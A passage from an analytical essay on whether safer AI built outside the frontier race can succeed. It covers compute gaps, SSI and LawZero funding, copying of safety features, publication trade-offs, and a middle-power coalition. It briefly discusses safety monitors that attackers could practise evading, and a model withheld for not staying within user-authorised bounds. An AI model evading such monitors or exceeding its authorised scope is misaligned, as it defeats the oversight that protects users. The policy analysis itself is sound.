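Outsiders would have more time to catch up if scaling stopped improving frontier models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has put the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at about 50 per cent. If they are, the frontier's lead in computing power might matter less, and an outsider could find a missing idea first. But most leading researchers expect scaling to keep making models more powerful in the near future. Transformer considers it increasingly likely that language models will reach some threshold of general intelligence first, since their developers now want AI to improve itself.

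A deliberate halt would be more dependable. If frontier developers stopped while the outsiders' effective compute kept growing 15-fold a year, the outsiders would close a 10,000-fold gap in 3.4 years, the same as their original delay. In the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, they would close a gap of 15-fold to 225-fold. In a pause as long as Anthropic's six-week delay, they would close a gap of only about 1.4-fold, even if every frontier developer joined in.

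These figures hold only if outsiders could keep growing at the old rate without new frontier algorithms to copy, and if rules slow frontier developers more than everyone else. Amodei's proposed waiting periods would do this because they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Another commenter on Wiblin's interview considers Scientist AI more promising if a global ban on superintelligence comes first, so that developers can adopt the design and work on it carefully.

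A law that slowed everyone equally would leave the shortfall in effective compute unchanged, but it would still help a project in MIRI's position, which needed more years of research rather than more chips.

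## Whether a working alternative would stay outside the race

The last premise of the case for building outside the race is that people would use a safer system without starting another race. If an outsider's design works, its makers may have to pay for it by competing with frontier developers, or frontier developers may copy the parts they want. The design may also make it easier for companies and governments to agree on limits. More than one of these could happen.

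### How outsiders become competitors

OpenAI began as an outsider, founded in 2015 as a nonprofit so that the need for profit would not distort its research. Large models cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money for computing power. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* describes a later clash between Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as a dispute over this change. Sutskever saw OpenAI as a nonprofit and wanted to limit its models for safety's sake. Altman, who wanted a profit-making company, prevailed after an attempt to remove him failed.

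Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its purpose. It held back the first Claude, but by the end of 2026 it was among the leaders of the race, had sold shares to the public and had dropped its pledge to pause.

Neither company has entirely abandoned its aims. Anthropic delayed its next model, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within bounds and avoiding "laziness" when a task gets difficult, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. An outsider that sold agents would face the same trade-off, because customers pay for finished tasks.

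Two companies are a small sample, and they stand out because they reached the frontier. MIRI also set out to make AI safer and never joined the race, but it did not produce a working system. The precedents suggest that groups that reach the frontier tend to need funding that brings commercial pressure.

Sutskever tried to avoid that pressure with his next company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which he founded in June 2024. SSI said that having no other products would insulate its work from short-term commercial demands. Its website promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", as quoted by Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

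Two years later SSI had released no product and given no public demonstration, yet investors valued it at about $32 billion, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). In July 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest in SSI and give it access to its newest computing platform, which should increase SSI's training capacity tenfold. SSI had previously relied on chips from Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is also an investor. SSI was founded to escape the race, but it depends on the race's main chip supplier and on the owner of a frontier developer.

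SSI's investors may also be losing patience. Globes reported in August that some of them were thought to be pressing for progress towards a product, and that one had said SSI would launch a language model within days. SSI did not appear to have done so by early December. There is little evidence of this pressure, but if SSI sells a language model before it has a safe superintelligence, it will have given up the main feature of its plan.

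Investors can be patient for a while. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 new AI research companies that had raised $23 billion in two years, although fewer than 35 per cent of them sold anything. SSI raised roughly a third of the money.

LawZero has no shareholders, and Bengio wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that its purpose was to put safety before "commercial imperatives". Most of its money now comes from governments. Canada has promised 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany 100 million euros, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. But governments have competitive aims too. In LawZero's announcement, Canada's industry minister, Mélanie Joly, linked the investment to helping Canadian industries "compete and succeed".

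LawZero would need far more money to build a frontier-scale system, and would have to raise it from governments, donors or companies. A government might want a national champion in return, and a company might want a product.

### What frontier developers would copy

Frontier developers have more reason to copy features that make their models more capable than features that only make them safer. How much harm this copying does depends on whether they can adopt the capability features without the safety features.

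A monitor is easy to separate from the rest of Scientist AI, and it would help wherever developers used it. If it cost little to run and rarely blocked harmless work, every developer might adopt it, especially after the attack on Hugging Face. The race would then continue with fewer accidents.

Developers could also offset the benefit of a monitor by taking more risks. Suppose their agents attempt 100 seriously harmful actions a year and the monitor stops 90. If confidence in the monitor leads developers to run ten times as many agents, 100 harmful actions will get through each year, as many as with the original number of agents and no monitor. And if all the developers use the same monitor, a blind spot in it will leave all of them exposed.

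The more efficiently an alternative learns, the worse it would be for frontier developers to adopt it. If Bengio is right that Scientist AI's training could make models more capable, a frontier developer could convert its own training data the way LawZero plans to, then apply its usual reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning would break consequence invariance, so the resulting agent would be more capable but lack the safety guarantee.

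If the borrowed method halved the computing power needed for a given capability, and effective compute grew 15-fold a year, later milestones would arrive about three months sooner (ln 2 / ln 15 ≈ 0.26 years). Conjecture warns about this kind of capability externality, which would be largest for the most successful alternatives.

SSI might one day provide an example. Globes reports speculation that its model can update its own weights while reading a document, which would let it keep learning after release. Rivals would want this ability whether or not it was safe. Some experts expect it to make the model safer, but it could also make testing harder, because the model in use would differ from the one testers examined.

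### Whether the builders should publish

Developers outside the race need to publish something, because nobody has reason to trust that a design is safe if only its makers can check it. But publishing also makes the design easier to copy, so the best choice depends on what they would release.

| What the builders could release | Benefit | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Safety arguments and test results | Others can find mistakes | Results may show rivals which ideas work |
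| A working monitor | Every developer can use it | Attackers can practise getting past it |
| The training method | Others can reproduce and improve the design | Rivals can keep the capability and drop the safety |
| The trained model's weights | Independent researchers can study the system fully | Anyone can retrain it or turn it into an agent |

Publishing the training method would do the most good if rivals could not get its efficiency without its safeguards, because copying it would then make them safer. If the safeguards were easy to remove, the builders might publish their tests but show the method only to regulators and independent evaluators.

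LawZero has published the mathematics behind Scientist AI, which lets critics examine its assumptions. SSI has been much more secretive. Exame reports that Nvidia invested only after gaining "rare access" to SSI's research, but the public has seen none of it. Secrecy may keep a dangerous method from rivals, but it also protects an investment. A company that says it is withholding results for safety should therefore at least let independent evaluators check them. Publicly funded developers can also have reasons for secrecy other than safety, because a government that pays for technological sovereignty may not want a foreign company to have the results.

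### How a cheap safe design could change the race

The alignment tax partly determines which kind of game the developers are playing. In the earlier example of two developers, a reckless developer beat a careful one 80 per cent of the time, and each developer valued its rival's safe win at 40. Two careful developers each had an expected payoff of 68.6, and two reckless ones 56. The next table shows what happens if a better design reduces the advantage of recklessness and the other assumptions stay the same.

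| Chance that a reckless developer beats a careful one | Payoff for being reckless against a careful rival | Payoff for being careful against a reckless rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71.8 | 45.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 67.8 | 51.8 | Assurance game |
| 60% | 63.7 | 58.4 | Care is best whatever the rival does |

At 70 per cent, a developer prefers to be careful if it trusts its rival to be careful too, so inspections could be enough to sustain an agreement. At 60 per cent, it doesn't need an agreement. Even a developer that saw no value in its rival winning safely would be careful at 59 per cent or lower.

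An outsider could therefore make the race safer without winning it or selling anything. But the calculation relies on developers believing that recklessness raises the risk of catastrophe from 2 to 20 per cent. A developer that saw no extra danger would act recklessly for even a small advantage.

A working design would also help regulators. A law requiring a safeguard is hard to pass if nobody has built the safeguard or if it would make AI useless. Once a monitor exists and its cost is known, a government can require developers to use it or something at least as good. Companies could no longer claim that compliance was impossible, though they could still argue that it was too expensive.

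### A coalition of middle powers

Bengio wants countries other than the United States and China to build safe systems together. Under the simple treaty he described to Wiblin, members would develop advanced AI safely, would not use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily, and would share the benefits. The coalition might begin with democracies. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, and a technically safe system could still serve a dictator. He sees joint control as protection against that.

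*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio co-wrote, proposes that members pool computing power, data and early training runs. They could also try to bring researchers home, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China. The plan also relies on demand from industries that need AI to be reliable before they can use it widely.

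The most obvious objection is the shortage of computing power. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. That leaves about 10 per cent for all countries outside the United States and China, less than a seventh of the American share. The gap with any one company is smaller, because several American companies divide their country's capacity. But the EU's share was 12 per cent at the start of 2023, according to Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 66* (2026), so Europe has been falling behind.

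Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argue that middle powers cannot realistically catch up. They advise each country to align with one superpower and secure some leverage over it, as the Netherlands has through its chipmaking machines. Leicht also told Aventine that he could not imagine countries contributing large sums without fighting over who controls the result. Bengio acknowledged the difficulty but replied that countries should at least start practising how to govern such systems jointly.

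Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also doubts that a coalition could match American spending. The EU is offering up to 10 billion euros of public money for large AI computing centres, while five American companies are expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. Brookings recommends focusing on industrial AI for places such as hospitals, railways and power grids, where security and legal control can matter more than price. Designs that people can verify might do well there, but general-purpose agents would still come from frontier developers.

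A coalition would also depend on American chips. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and Brookings warns that Washington could attach conditions to such sales. In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. The order gives other countries a reason to want their own systems and shows how the United States might obstruct them.

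The United States might also lead a coalition of its own. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for one at the G7 summit in June, and that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead it. Such a coalition would have the chips but would leave power where Bengio fears it is already too concentrated.

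Even a successful middle-power coalition could make the race worse. Abecassis and colleagues want it to reach the frontier and then "track or even surpass" it, which would add another competitor, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model that usually makes everyone less careful. The treaty could restrain its members, but not the United States or China. A coalition that required safeguards in exchange for access to its markets would avoid this problem. Bengio also supports outside control of all developers. In October, he and Geoffrey Hinton joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

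### A network with no owner

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues that no company or government should control advanced AI. His system, Hyperon, combines neural networks with logical reasoning and a program that improves other programs through a kind of evolution. It is meant to run on ordinary computers around the world, coordinated by a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant controls.

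Goertzel expects AGI to spread whatever governments do, because it will not need giant data centres. The choice would then be between kinds of open system. He rejects the usual practice of publishing a model's weights, because anyone who has them can train the safeguards away. People could copy the software of his network but not its many participants, the shared world model they keep updating, or the record of who is trustworthy, so a copy would fall behind. People could also read much of the system's reasoning, and its participants' interests would be closer to humanity's than a company's or a state's are.

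Goertzel concedes three weaknesses. Even a copy much less intelligent than the network could help terrorists design a biological weapon, and a fast response cannot undo the release of a pathogen. A state might rebuild enough of the network to compete with it. And wealthy participants might gain control of its decisions, a problem he calls unsolved.

Goertzel's plan also conflicts with the main proposals for slowing AI down. Regulators can hope to verify a pause because frontier training needs large, visible data centres. If Hyperon achieved AGI on ordinary computers, regulators would lose that means of control. Goertzel accepts this and considers such a pause unenforceable anyway. But if AGI would otherwise have required data centres for another ten years, his success would have removed ten years in which a pause was possible.

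Hyperon has yet to show that it can compete. Goertzel says his team is close to outperforming large language models in some important ways, but he is judging his own project. People also wouldn't be able to interpret the whole system easily, because its neural networks would be as hard to interpret as any others.

### Developers who refuse the safer design

An alternative system, whatever its form, does not stop anyone from building something more dangerous. Suppose five developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 22.6 per cent. If an outsider adds a system with a 0.1 per cent chance and the others change nothing, the total rises to 22.7 per cent. If four of the five developers adopt the safer design, the total falls to 5.4 per cent, and almost all of the remaining risk comes from the fifth.

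The strategy therefore needs developers to adopt the design, perhaps because it is cheap or profitable, governments to forbid the dangerous alternatives, or the safer system to get far enough ahead to defend people against the others. To get that lead, its builders would have to win the race they wanted to avoid.

Some supporters hope that an honest predictor's forecasts would persuade people to be careful. One commenter on Wiblin's interview imagined asking it how likely a plan for aligning superintelligence was to end in disaster, and getting an answer such as 88.5 per cent. Another replied that only a few people would listen. Many would ask the predictor how to build superintelligence, and others would go ahead with a plan they knew would probably fail, because they feared that someone more reckless would get there first.

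Bengio agrees that a safe design is not enough. He told Wiblin that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell a system to fend for itself, and he wants international agreements alongside the technical work. The disagreement is about timing. Building a working system is urgent if it would persuade governments to act. If they will act only after a disaster or a treaty, the system may have little effect until then, while any capability it reveals could speed up the race immediately.
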